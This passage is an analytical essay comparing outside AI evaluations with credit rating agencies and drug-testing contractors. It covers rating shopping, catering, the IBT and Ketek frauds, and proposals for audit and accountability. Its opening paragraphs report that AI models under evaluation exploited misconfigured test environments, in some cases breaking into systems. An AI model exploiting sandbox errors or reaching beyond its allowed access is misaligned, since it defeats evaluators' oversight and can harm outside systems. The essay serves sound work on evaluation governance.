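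AISI ran both the test and the machines, so it was clear who had to explain what went wrong. Within about a week it had named the models, counted their actions and given the times of detection. It also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that the institute had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests. AISI could then resume most of its evaluations.

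A developer that runs its own tests could be just as clear about who is responsible, but it would still have to check its machines. After the July incidents, Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations and found several misconfigured test environments there too. Its models had made use of the errors, though none had broken into an outside system.

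## Credit rating agencies and mortgage securities

For more than a century, credit rating agencies have sold outside judgements of how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. They publish these judgements as letter grades, from triple-A for the safest bonds down to D for those in default. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the three largest agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, gave triple-A grades to tens of thousands of securities built from American home loans. Many of those grades were too generous, and many buyers relied on them instead of examining the securities. These are separate failures, because a buyer who does some analysis can recognise a biased grade, and even unbiased grades can lead buyers to stop doing their own analysis.

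### From home loans to triple-A bonds

To make a mortgage security, a bank bought several thousand home loans and placed them in a trust. The trust sold bonds in slices called tranches and repaid them from the borrowers' monthly payments. Senior tranches had first claim on those payments, and junior tranches took the first losses.

Suppose a trust holds $1 billion of loans and sells $800 million of senior bonds and $200 million of junior ones. If 30% of the loans default and selling the houses recovers half of what those borrowers owed, the trust loses $150 million and the junior bonds absorb all of it. If half the loans default, with the same recovery rate, the loss is $250 million. The junior bonds are then worthless, and the senior bonds lose $50 million, or about 6%.

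A rating agency's main job was to estimate how bad the losses could get, because that determined how large the junior tranches had to be before the senior ones deserved a triple-A rating. Banks wanted the junior tranches small, since buyers accepted lower interest on triple-A bonds. In a typical deal built from subprime loans, which went to borrowers with poor credit records, 80–95% of the bonds were triple-A.

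Banks then pooled the riskier tranches from many earlier deals into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and sliced them again. A CDO's safety depended on the pooled tranches not defaulting together. If a CDO holds 100 securities that each have a 10% chance of default, and they default independently, the chance of more than 20 defaults is below 0.1%. If they either all default or all survive, that chance is 10%. A nationwide fall in house prices makes defaults more likely to happen together, so a bond judged very safe could be risky if the estimate of how closely defaults are linked was slightly wrong.

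The bank that arranged a mortgage security chose which agencies would rate it and paid their fees, an arrangement known as issuer pays. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the three largest agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex securities.

Banks, funds and regulators all used the grades. Under US rules in force from 2002, a bank needed about $1.60 of capital for every $100 of triple-A mortgage securities it held, but $4 for every $100 of ordinary home loans. A bank could therefore sell its loans, buy triple-A bonds made from similar ones and need less than half as much capital. Other rules limited money market funds to highly rated debt, and many pension funds set similar limits for themselves, so a high grade was useful to banks and funds whether or not it was accurate.

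### What happened to the triple-A securities

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, used Moody's as a case study of the rating agencies in its 2011 report. According to *Opening Remarks of Chairman Phil Angelides* (Angelides, 2010), Moody's rated 42,625 residential mortgage securities triple-A from 2000 to 2007. It gave 9,029 of those ratings in 2006, more than 30 every working day. The triple-A mortgage securities from that year were worth $869 billion, and Moody's later downgraded 83% of them. By comparison, only six private companies in the United States held a triple-A rating from Moody's in early 2010.

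A small fall in house prices was enough to show that the ratings were too high. Angelides pointed out that prices had fallen only about 4% from their peak when Moody's began its mass downgrades in July 2007.

The 83% figure counts downgrades, which are changes of opinion, and it greatly overstates how much money buyers of these bonds lost. By 2013 the average loss on triple-A mortgage securities was only a few per cent of their value. But small losses were enough to do serious damage. The Commission found that, by one measure, some investment banks had borrowed so heavily that a fall of less than 3% in the value of their assets could wipe them out. Many had lent or borrowed on the assumption that a triple-A bond would hold its value.

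The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the credit rating agencies "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction" and concluded that the crisis could not have happened without them. It blamed the failures at Moody's on pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, the pursuit of market share, flawed computer models, too few staff and a lack of public oversight. Only some of these causes are conflicts of interest. An agency with no stake in the result could still have used a bad model of house prices and issued wrong ratings.

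### How honest raters can produce a biased rating

When issuers pay for ratings, the published ratings can be too high even if no agency deliberately inflates a grade. An issuer can ask several agencies for an opinion and publish only the best one, a practice called rating shopping. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, from *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, each agency's estimate is right on average, but the published ratings are still too high.

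An example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a bond's true quality is 70 on a scale of 100, and each rater's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. With two raters, the higher estimate equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average is unbiased, so the bias in the higher estimate is the mean of half the gap, which is 1/√π ≈ 0.56 standard deviations, or 5.6 points. With three raters, the bias in the highest estimate is 3/(2√π) ≈ 0.85 standard deviations, or 8.5 points.

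| Raters the issuer consults | Average bias, in standard deviations | Average published score (true quality 70) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 75.6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 78.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 85.4 |

The bias grows with the number of competing raters and the size of their errors. If the standard deviation of those errors were one point instead of ten, consulting three raters would raise the score by less than one point, and an issuer would have little reason to shop around. Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain when ratings became inflated. Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s without any obvious disaster. They argue that issuers gained little from shopping around when bonds were simple, but that it became worthwhile as securities became more complex and raters disagreed more.

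Investors who knew how many agencies an issuer had consulted could correct for the bias. Ratings shopping does the most harm when the rejected opinions stay secret or when investors take the published grade at face value. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a market in which some investors trust ratings in this way and agencies may understate risk to win business. It finds that two competing agencies can serve investors worse than one, because an issuer that dislikes one agency's rating can turn to the other.

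Bolton and colleagues propose that issuers pay before the agency suggests a rating, and that every rating an agency produces be made public. The agency then earns the same fee whatever it finds, and the issuer can't hide a bad rating. Skreta and Veldkamp consider letting investors commission the ratings instead. This would reduce the bias, but the market for information might collapse, probably because investors have little reason to buy a rating they can learn from someone else.

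The same arithmetic applies to AI evaluations, except that a developer would usually prefer the lowest estimate of danger. METR's time horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely, which suggests the errors could be large. There are currently too few AI evaluators for developers to shop around much, but developers can withhold unwelcome findings in other ways. METR's spring pilot let companies withdraw silently, so readers of its report on four companies could not tell whether a fifth had left. Requiring developers to list every evaluation they commission, including unfinished ones, would address this more easily than changing who pays for evaluations.

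### Did payment and competition change the ratings?

The best evidence on how payment affects ratings comes from 1970 to 1974, when Moody's had started charging issuers but S&P still charged investors. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid for them. After S&P switched to charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

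Jiang and colleagues found that S&P raised its grades only for bonds with a stronger conflict of interest, meaning those that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality. This pattern is more informative than the increase alone, because a general change in S&P's methods would probably have affected other bonds too. A change in the economy should have moved Moody's grades as well. But the comparison can't show which level was correct, since S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid. It also concerns ordinary corporate bonds, which are much simpler than CDOs.

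Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied Fitch's growth into a third large rating agency alongside S&P and Moody's. They compared the two older agencies' corporate ratings as Fitch's market share varied between industries and over time. Where Fitch gained market share, the older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. Their ratings also matched bond yields less closely, which suggests that investors were getting less information from them.

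This evidence is weaker than the evidence from 1974 because Fitch did not expand at random and may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were changing for other reasons. In a 2015 study, Kee-Hong Bae and colleagues allowed for unobserved differences between industries and found no evidence that competition from Fitch had inflated ratings. The case against competition therefore depends a good deal on theory and on what happened in CDOs.

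For CDOs, researchers could compare an agency's grades with the output of its own model. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 and found that a leading agency frequently allowed a larger triple-A tranche than its main model supported. In an earlier version of the paper, they put the average excess at 12.1%.

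Such adjustments can be legitimate, because an experienced analyst may know something the model leaves out, but they should then make the grades more accurate. Griffin and Tang found that the adjustments made the grades less accurate, in the direction that pleased the client. The CDOs with the smallest triple-A tranches under the model received the largest increases, and those with larger increases later suffered more severe downgrades. AI evaluators also have to use judgement when their tests can't settle a question, as Anthropic did when it relied on a staff survey for Claude Opus 4.6. A record of what the tests alone implied would let outsiders look for the same pattern.

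The CDO evidence also suggests that shopping only partly explains the inflated ratings. If honest raters disagreed and issuers hid the worse grade, a tranche with two published triple-A grades should have been safer than a tranche with one. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that triple-A tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often. It also found that agencies adjusted their grades upwards when a rival's assumptions were more lenient, which it calls catering. Shopping probably happened as well, since tranches rated only by S&P were more likely to be downgraded than those rated by Moody's or Fitch. But more than 80% of tranches had two or three ratings, so issuers often had no worse grade to hide.

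Catering is harder to fix than shopping, because publishing every opinion exposes shopping but does little about raters who have already moved their standards towards those of their most lenient competitor. Mark Froeba (2010), who had worked at Moody's, described this pressure to the Commission: "Moody's best answer could never be much better than its competitors' worst answers." He said the agency's ratings stayed accurate for the kinds of security where it faced no competition. This is one insider's account, but it agrees with the CDO studies.

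Changing who pays would not remove every reason for a generous grade. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that the Egan-Jones Rating Company, which investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. A higher grade can benefit investors by letting them hold a bond that pays more without setting aside more capital. Where a rule rewards a good grade, both the buyer and the seller may want it inflated.

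### Buyers who stopped judging for themselves

Inflated ratings would have done less harm if more buyers had examined the securities themselves, as some did. In *Do Investors Rely Only on Ratings?* (2009), the economist Manuel Adelino asked whether the interest investors demanded on new mortgage securities predicted their performance. Buyers who did their own analysis should have demanded more interest on the riskier of two securities with the same grade.

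For mortgage securities rated below triple-A, higher yields at issue predicted more downgrades and defaults, even among securities with the same rating, so buyers knew something about the risk that the ratings did not reflect. Yields did not predict the later performance of triple-A securities, which were supposedly the safest and made up most of the market. Their buyers seem to have had little information beyond the rating.

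This result has other possible explanations. Checking a security costs money, and a buyer who expects almost no losses may reasonably decide not to do it. Some buyers may have done the analysis and missed the same risk the agencies missed, a national fall in house prices. Others may have cared mainly about the favourable capital treatment. Adelino's finding shows that triple-A buyers did not tell good securities from bad, but it can't show that they had lost the ability to do so.

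The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found similar behaviour inside the banks. Citigroup held $40 billion of highly rated mortgage securities, and its chief executive told the Commission that a position like that would "not in any way have excited my attention". The co-head of the bank's investment arm spent less than 1% of his time on them. Merrill Lynch's senior managers were surprised to learn that the firm held $55 billion of supposedly super-safe mortgage securities, which later lost billions. Managers had come to treat a triple-A grade as a reason not to examine a security, so the largest holdings received little attention.

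The Financial Stability Board (2010), an international body that co-ordinates financial regulators, put some of the blame on regulators, writing that the use of ratings in official rules gave them a "seal of approval" and contributed to a decline in the ability of banks and investors to assess credit risk. This is the closest parallel in finance to the claim that relying on outsiders weakens in-house judgement. However, the Board was giving the considered opinion of experienced supervisors and did not measure how skills had changed. Cheap ratings may have let banks shrink their credit teams, or let investors who never had such teams enter the market.

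The Board also warned against many institutions following the same grade. If a rule allows funds to hold only triple-A bonds, a downgrade forces them all to sell at once. Prices fall, and other holders suffer losses that may force them to sell too. If institutions judged the bonds independently, they would spread their selling over time, and some buyers would be willing to disagree with the agencies.

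### Removing ratings from the rules

The Financial Stability Board's *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (October 2010) called on governments to remove ratings from laws and regulations where they could. Banks and investors were to make their own credit assessments instead of using ratings mechanically. They could still consult the agencies, but needed enough expertise to decide when a rating was wrong. The principles also cover private contracts that require more collateral after a downgrade.

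The United States had already gone further. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform law, gave federal agencies one year from July 2010 to review every rule that relied on credit ratings. They then had to replace the references to ratings with whatever standard of creditworthiness they thought appropriate. National banks, for example, can no longer treat a security as investment grade just because a rating agency has said so. They must determine for themselves that the issuer can repay and that the risk of default is low.

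For mortgage securities and CDOs, US bank capital rules replaced ratings with a formula that uses the size of the junior tranches and how many loans are behind on payments. Removing ratings from the rules therefore did not always return the judgement to the bank. A bank that enters the numbers and accepts the result may understand its securities no better than before. No one can shop around for a more lenient formula, which is an improvement on ratings, but a mistake in the formula affects every bank that uses it.

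State insurance regulators, whom section 939A does not cover, found another way around the problem. They stopped relying on ratings for insurers' mortgage securities and hired the investment firms Pimco and BlackRock to estimate losses instead. The insurers did not choose these evaluators. Bo Becker and Marcus Opp found in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking* (2013) that the new estimates were informative, but that the accompanying rule change greatly reduced the capital insurers had to hold. Better outside judgement therefore didn't make the system more cautious, because the regulators had also changed how they used it.

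Dodd-Frank also made the agencies easier to sue and punish. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang found in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015) that after the law passed, agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. The agencies seem to have protected themselves by becoming harsher without becoming more accurate. An AI evaluator that faced heavy penalties for missing a danger, and none for a false alarm, might do the same.

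Issuers still pay the agencies that rate their securities. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that Dodd-Frank had done little to change this, and that the Senate subcommittee wanted regulators to rank agencies by the accuracy of their ratings. Congress also told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study a system in which a board would assign agencies to new securities, much like the pooled fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose for AI. The SEC published its study in 2012 but never adopted the system. Some of the old problems have also persisted. In 2020, reported figures for CDOs backed by company loans implied that 8% of their triple-A tranches did not meet S&P's modelling criteria.

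The Financial Stability Board's *Reducing Reliance on Credit Ratings* still describes the original problem as reliance on ratings "at the expense of effective in-house analysis". None of the evidence on the reforms measures whether that analysis has recovered. A regulator can count the rules that mention ratings much more easily than it can test whether a bank's staff would reject a bad triple-A bond. To test this, it could give several banks the same unrated securities, ask them to estimate the losses, and compare their estimates with the actual losses.

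### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In the mortgage market, the people who had lost the ability to judge the securities themselves, or never had it, were mainly the investors who relied on the ratings. Issuers hired the agencies to persuade others, and the issuers usually knew more about the loans than anyone else. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that major firms had sampled the loans they were packaging, learned that many did not meet lending standards, and sold the securities without telling investors. An AI developer is in the issuer's position because it chooses the evaluator and often knows the most about the model. The customers, governments and members of the public who read its system cards are more like the investors who bought triple-A securities than the developer is.

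The mortgage case is therefore stronger evidence that outside evaluation can make readers complacent than that it can make developers less competent. A reader who sees a respected evaluator's name in a system card and doesn't check what the evaluator tested is making the same mistake as investors who bought triple-A mortgage securities without checking what the rating agencies had assessed.

Citigroup and Merrill Lynch, however, both created mortgage securities and kept large amounts of them. Some of their employees knew what issuers knew, but their senior managers trusted the ratings on the securities the banks kept. This part of the story applies most directly to AI developers, because a developer also keeps its product and uses it internally, often before release. The team that arranged an evaluation may know its limits well, while the executives who decide what to do with the model see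 only that it passed.

Regulation also pushed finance to depend on credit ratings, and AI regulation has so far mostly not done the same with evaluations. Banks could hold less capital against triple-A bonds, and some funds could hold little else. Until recently, a favourable evaluation gave an AI developer no legal permission, though the new audit laws could begin to change that. If a law allowed developers to skip safeguards because an approved evaluator had found no danger, they would have the same reason to seek a lenient evaluator that banks had to seek a lenient agency. A law that requires an evaluation but doesn't reward a particular result creates less of this pressure.

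The most important difference is that mortgage borrowers eventually defaulted. Investigators then had tens of thousands of rated securities with known outcomes, and could show that the agency's adjustments had made its ratings worse. Prosecutors could also use the evidence, and in 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the US Justice Department and several states over its ratings. But rising house prices had hidden the errors for years, because borrowers who couldn't pay could sell the house or refinance.

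Errors about dangerous AI capabilities may stay hidden much longer than errors in mortgage ratings. If an evaluator wrongly concludes that a model can't help build a biological weapon, nobody will notice until someone tries to use it for that, and even then a safeguard may stop them without exposing the error. There are also far fewer models than mortgage securities, so a bad evaluator could go years without a visible failure. AI evaluators could get some of the missing feedback by recording numerical predictions, such as the chance that a model given better tools will complete a specified task within six months, and having another team check them later. These checks would show whether evaluators who depend on developers tend to underestimate what models can do, though they wouldn't directly test the evaluators' judgement about catastrophes.

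## Contract research organisations in drug testing

Drug companies pay outside firms, called contract research organisations (CROs), to do some or all of the testing on products they hope to sell. In this respect, drug companies resemble AI developers more than the banks that bought credit ratings did. Those banks mainly wanted a grade to show investors, but a drug company also needs the results to decide whether to keep developing its product. The drug company, known as the sponsor, applies for permission to sell the drug. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the evidence and decides whether to approve the drug.

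### What drug companies hand over

Drug testing usually begins with toxicology studies, in which a laboratory gives the drug to animals and looks for harm, followed by trials in people. Someone has to write the protocol (the plan for the trial), recruit doctors to treat patients under it, visit the doctors to check their records, analyse the data and prepare the application to the FDA. US regulations (eCFR) define a contract research organisation (CRO) as an independent contractor that takes on one or more of the sponsor's obligations. A CRO might do one of these jobs or run the whole trial.

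Large trials create a lot of work for a short time. Study 3014, a safety trial of the antibiotic Ketek, enrolled about 24,000 patients at some 1,800 sites in a single winter. Few companies would want to keep enough staff all year to oversee that many doctors. A CRO can move its staff from one client's trial to the next.

Azoulay (2004), in *Capturing Knowledge within and across Firm Boundaries*, found that drug companies were more likely to outsource the running of data-intensive trials and to assign knowledge-intensive ones to their own teams. Roughly, a data-intensive trial collects a large volume of routine measurements, while a knowledge-intensive one is more likely to teach the company something new about a drug or disease. An earlier version, *Acquiring Knowledge Within and Across Firm Boundaries* (2003), used data on individual projects at 53 firms. The pattern remained after he allowed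 for several other explanations.

Azoulay traces the difference to how the two kinds of company manage people. A CRO can offer strong rewards for a narrow set of tasks that are easy to monitor, such as collecting complete records on time. Those rewards work badly when an employee's most valuable contribution is noticing something unexpected, because nobody can measure that in advance and staff will neglect it for work that pays. Drug companies give their own teams pay that varies less and rely more on managers' opinions of their work.

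Drug companies have used contract research organisations since the mid-1980s and can still develop drugs. This is only modest reassurance that AI developers can outsource evaluations without losing skills, because drug companies tended to keep in-house the trials that taught them most, whereas AI developers often hire outsiders for the subjects where their own staff have the most to learn. Azoulay studied which work drug companies outsourced but did not measure whether their skills declined afterwards.

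### Industrial Bio-Test

In the 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. It ran about 22,000 toxicology studies for scores of companies, according to Rosner and Markowitz in *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It*. These made up 35% to 40% of all the tests done in the country's private laboratories. Companies used the results, some of which were fraudulent, to support applications to the FDA and to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which registers pesticides.

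FDA inspectors discovered the problem on a routine visit in 1976. *Testing fraud* (2005), a short history by Monsanto, an IBT client, explains that they found discrepancies between the laboratory's raw data and its reports. A client that read only the finished report could not have seen them. The EPA then ordered an audit of every IBT study that companies had used to support a pesticide registration.

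The share of studies that failed seems to have been very high. ExposedbyCMD, an advocacy site, reports that EPA officials privately estimated that 80% of the IBT data they had received for chemical registrations was non-existent, fraudulent or invalid. This is a second-hand figure from a critic of the industry, and it combines invented studies with real ones too poor to use. But the EPA acknowledged that it had registered some pesticides based on IBT's data and that many of them later needed lengthy retesting. Monsanto had to repeat toxicology studies of its original Roundup weedkiller.

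In October 1983, a federal court in Chicago found three former IBT officials guilty of fraud. Rosner and Markowitz write that the convictions included employees of Monsanto, one of IBT's clients, as well as IBT. Other clients may have trusted the reports. Many must have employed toxicologists, yet it took a government inspector with access to the raw data to expose the fraud. IBT's failure affected many clients at once, as Irregular's open internet connection did.

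A wider FDA survey found similar problems at other laboratories, as RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk* recounts. The FDA responded with rules on good laboratory practice, which took effect in June 1979, and the EPA introduced its own version. The FDA's rules require each study to have a director responsible for it. Laboratories must also have a quality assurance unit whose members don't work on the studies they check, and must keep the raw data so that an inspector can reconstruct the results.

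These rules make fraud harder to hide, but a laboratory could follow all of them and still measure the wrong kind of harm. Inspections are also rare. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the EPA inspected between 51 and 80 laboratories a year from 2009 to 2013, out of an estimated 1,400 that did studies for pesticide registrations. At that rate, a typical laboratory would wait between 17 and 28 years for a visit.

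### The contractor's warning about Ketek

The Ketek case went wrong in a different way, because the contractor noticed the fraud and told its client. Aventis, the drug's maker, ran Study 3014 to gather more evidence on side effects before the FDA decided whether to approve Ketek. It hired PPD, a CRO, to monitor the doctors taking part. The fullest account is the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Ketek Clinical Study Fraud* (2008), the record of a hearing at which employees of both companies and three FDA criminal investigators testified.

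Aventis paid doctors $400 for each patient they enrolled. Anne Kirkman-Campbell, a doctor in Gadsden, Alabama, enrolled 407, which would have earned her about $163,000. The protocol recommended no more than 50 patients per site, and another doctor in the same town had enrolled 12.

Aventis sent its own auditor, who had just joined the company, to her clinic in January 2002. He expected about 100 patients but found more than 300. He spent nearly all his time on consent forms and checked only about ten patients' medical records. He told his colleagues that he was uncomfortable with the site, and enrolment closed within days.

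Ann Marie Cisneros, a senior monitor at PPD, visited in February. Every consent form she reviewed had a problem. Kirkman-Campbell had enrolled patients within minutes of one another, sometimes on days when her office was closed, and none had dropped out. PPD staff also noticed that blood results from supposedly different patients looked too similar, which suggested that the clinic might have split one person's blood into several samples and labelled them as different people's.

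PPD described these concerns to Aventis in a conference call on 4 March. Douglas Loveland, the FDA agent who later led the investigation of Aventis, told the committee how the company dealt with each one:

| Warning sign | What Aventis did |
|---|---|
| Blood results looked too similar | A statistician compared them with another site's and found no proof of fraud |
| Patients enrolled about a minute apart | The company accepted that the doctor saw patients first and entered them in batches later |
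| Consent forms had altered dates and other errors | Staff wrote memos recording the errors and the doctor's retraining |
| One signature appeared to be forged | The allegation "fell off the radar" |

Loveland said that Aventis could answer each allegation separately, but that the answers were not convincing together. Suppose each of the four signs had a one-in-three chance of an innocent explanation, independent of the others. The chance that all four were innocent would be about 1% (1/81). The true figure would be higher because the signs weren't independent, since a careless doctor could easily make several kinds of mistake. Even so, a team that clears each warning separately can miss how suspicious they are together.

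Aventis also used the wrong standard for deciding whether to submit the data. Its study director told Loveland that the company would submit the data unless it had reasonable proof of fraud. The FDA needs reliable data, and carelessly kept records can be unreliable even if nobody has lied. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if an evaluator showed that the safety tests were unreliable and the developer still treated the model as safe until the evaluator proved it was dangerous.

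### What reached the FDA

In June 2002, PPD told Aventis that it was still getting contradictory information from a trial site about which patients had given consent and which drug they had taken. Aventis's project manager replied that it was "too late to change anything in the database". On 23 July, Aventis submitted the study to the FDA, including Kirkman-Campbell's data, without having told the agency about PPD's suspicions.

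FDA inspectors found the fraud anyway, on a routine inspection that October. In a later notice to Kirkman-Campbell, the FDA (2007) said it was concerned that she had enrolled fabricated and ineligible patients. She pleaded guilty to fraud and was sentenced to 57 months in prison. Aventis also audited ten of the sites that had enrolled the most patients, and all ten had significant problems that required corrective action. The patients had left the trial by then, so the company could correct little except the paperwork.

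In January 2003, an FDA advisory committee voted in favour of Ketek, partly because of Study 3014. Many committee members learned only years later how serious the problems with the study's data were. The FDA decided not to rely on the study, but approved the drug in 2004 on other evidence. After reports of severe liver damage, the FDA withdrew its approval for two of Ketek's three uses in 2007.

Punishing the sponsor proved difficult. An FDA agent had proposed a wider investigation in 2003, but the agency did not open one into Aventis until March 2006. Loveland concluded that he could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company knew the data were false when it submitted them. The prosecutors who declined the case thought a conviction highly unlikely because the FDA had not relied on the study and had approved Ketek anyway. In October 2007, the FDA sent the company a warning letter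 for failing to make its investigators follow the protocol and the regulations (FDA, 2007).

Sanofi-Aventis, which had absorbed Aventis, said that Aventis had submitted the study in good faith. Paul Chew, its head of US research, told the committee that Aventis had investigated the allegations but could not confirm them. He pointed out that FDA investigators could interview patients, which Aventis had not done. Aventis had also reported two other doctors in the study to the FDA, so it was not hiding every problem. But Chew accepted that Aventis should have called the FDA about Kirkman-Campbell as well.

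### Why the warning went no further

PPD found the fraud and told Aventis, even though Aventis was paying its fee. But Fred Eshelman, PPD's chief executive, testified that the contract gave his company no authority to remove a doctor from the study or report one to the FDA. Aventis had kept both responsibilities. Eshelman later added that PPD could still have contacted a regulator, subject to any duty of confidentiality, but it never did.

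Cisneros also telephoned Copernicus, the private ethics board that Aventis was paying to protect the study's patients. A staff member noted the call, but nobody passed the note to the board members. Copernicus also received 83 memos about errors at Kirkman-Campbell's site but did not review them, because its procedures at the time did not require it to. When the FDA began examining the site, PPD's lawyers called Cisneros, who had left the company, to remind her of her confidentiality agreement.

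At least four organisations, counting the FDA, could therefore have acted on the warning signs, and each had some reason to think that someone else was responsible for the next step. A contracted AI evaluator could easily end up in PPD's position. Its agreement may let it tell the developer anything but restrict what it can tell others, as METR's agreement with OpenAI restricted the sharing of non-public information. A clause allowing the evaluator to report a serious unresolved concern to a named government body would give it another way to raise that concern, without requiring the developer to publish its secrets.

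### Absorptive capacity

According to Loveland, PPD's staff recognised signs of fraud in the records of the automated telephone system that doctors used to enrol patients. To check PPD's warning, Aventis gave the records to its statistician, who did not know what fraud looked like in a clinical trial and concluded that Kirkman-Campbell was very good at using the system.

The ability missing here was what the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal had called absorptive capacity in a 1990 paper. They defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and use it. They argued that this ability depends on the firm's existing related knowledge, much of which comes from doing its own research. A firm that stopped working in a field would save money at first, but would gradually become worse at judging what others in the field told it.

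The damage could be hard to reverse. Cohen and Levinthal argued that a firm which stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail to notice important developments, and so see no reason to start investing again. If that is right, an AI developer that hands all its biology testing to a contractor might not realise that it needs biologists, because without them it could not see what was wrong with the contractor's reports. British engineers use the term "intelligent customer" for a client that keeps enough expertise to judge its contractors' work.

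The theory suggests that in-house research and outside knowledge make each other more useful, so a company that buys more testing has a stronger reason to keep some experts on staff. Cohen and Levinthal's evidence was indirect, however. They studied how much American manufacturers spent on research in different conditions, but did not test whether the bigger spenders were better at judging a contractor's work.

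The Ketek case fits the theory well, but a simpler explanation is that Aventis wanted to submit the study and a weak investigation let it do so. Loveland used both explanations. He told the committee that he was describing "a fairly incompetent system", but he had earlier written in an email that the company's conduct looked like extreme wilful blindness. The remedy depends on the explanation. If Aventis lacked knowledge, it needed people who had monitored trials themselves, but if it lacked the will, it needed to take the decision away from the team whose project was at stake. An AI developer can't easily tell which problem it has, so it would be wise to adopt both remedies.

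After the merger, Sanofi-Aventis added training on fraud, some of it taught by a former FDA official. It also began visiting sites soon after they enrolled their first patients, and capped enrolment until someone had checked the quality of the early data. These changes suggest that a failure by an outside party can lead a sponsor to rebuild its own ability to judge the work, though Sanofi-Aventis did so only under pressure from a criminal investigation and two congressional inquiries.

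### Are in-house tests any better?

IBT and Ketek became famous because they went wrong, so they can't show whether contracted testing is worse on average. In-house teams have conflicts of interest too. *Firm Boundaries and Incentives* (Da Rin, Larson and Testoni, 2025) studied drug companies that began to tie managers' pay to the progress of drug projects. The managers then moved more of the company's own drugs into clinical trials, and these drugs were less promising. An AI developer that paid its safety staff bonuses for launching models on time might see a similar effect.

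Some evidence on working with other firms is favourable. In a 2005 study of more than 900 firms, Patricia Danzon, Sean Nicholson and Nuno Sousa Pereira found that drugs developed in alliances between companies tended to be more likely to succeed in the later, more complex stages of testing. A company's own experience also greatly improved its chances in late-stage trials. These findings are consistent with outside help and in-house knowledge working best together. But alliance partners usually share the rewards if a drug succeeds, whereas a CRO working for a fee does not. Companies may also form alliances around their most promising drugs.

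Success is an awkward measure of how well a drug was tested, because a good trial of a bad drug should end in failure, just as a good evaluation of a dangerous model should find the danger. It would be fairer to compare how often inspectors find serious errors in trials run by CROs and in similar trials run by sponsors. For AI, one could give an in-house team and a contractor the same model with a known dangerous ability and see which finds it.

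### Who is legally responsible

US law lets a sponsor transfer any or all of its obligations for a trial to a contract research organisation (CRO). Under section 312.52 of the eCFR, the two parties must describe the transfer in writing, and the sponsor keeps any obligation the document leaves out. The CRO is subject to the same regulatory action as a sponsor for the obligations it takes on. The sponsor must also give the FDA the CRO's name and address and a list of the obligations transferred, according to the FDA's *New Drug Antibiotic and Biologic Drug Product Regulations Part 4*.

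The FDA sent its warning letter over the drug Ketek to the sponsor, Aventis, because Aventis had kept the duty to make a doctor comply or remove her from the trial. PPD, the contract research organisation, had agreed to monitor the doctors and report problems to Aventis, and had done so.

The international standard gives sponsors more of the responsibility. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules, adopted its *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* in January 2025, and the FDA issued it as final guidance that September (Galio, *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked*, 2026). The guideline uses the term "service provider" for CROs, laboratories, data companies and anyone else who does trial work for a sponsor or a doctor. A sponsor may delegate its activities but keeps ultimate responsibility for the conduct of the trial, the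 safety of participants and the integrity of the data, according to UCSF's *ICH-GCP E6(R3) Service Provider Changes* (2026).

The two approaches are compatible but differ in emphasis. The US regulation makes somebody answerable for each task and allows that to be the contractor. The guideline keeps the sponsor responsible even after it has contracted out the work. FDA guidance isn't legally binding in the way a regulation is, so a sponsor that had transferred an obligation in writing might still have a good defence in the United States.

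AI developers could adopt both ideas without waiting for a law. A contract could list each safety task and the company responsible for it, and make the developer responsible for any task not listed. Anthropic would then have known that checking Irregular's internet connection was its own job unless the contract said otherwise. If the developer published the list in the system card, outsiders could see which parts of the testing it had not done itself.

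### What AI testing lacks

FDA inspectors uncovered both frauds because they could visit the sites where the work was done and examine the original records. AI testing has no established equivalent. Readers of an outside evaluation usually see only a summary, while the transcripts stay with the evaluator or the developer. Before 1976, IBT's clients and regulators were in much the same position.

A fairly small audit of AI test data could catch fraud on that scale. If a tenth of an evaluator's reported results did not match its transcripts, an inspector who checked 30 results at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one mismatch (1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96). Random checks are much less likely to catch rare problems, such as the break-ins during Irregular's tests. They would also miss a badly designed test if the evaluator reported its results accurately.

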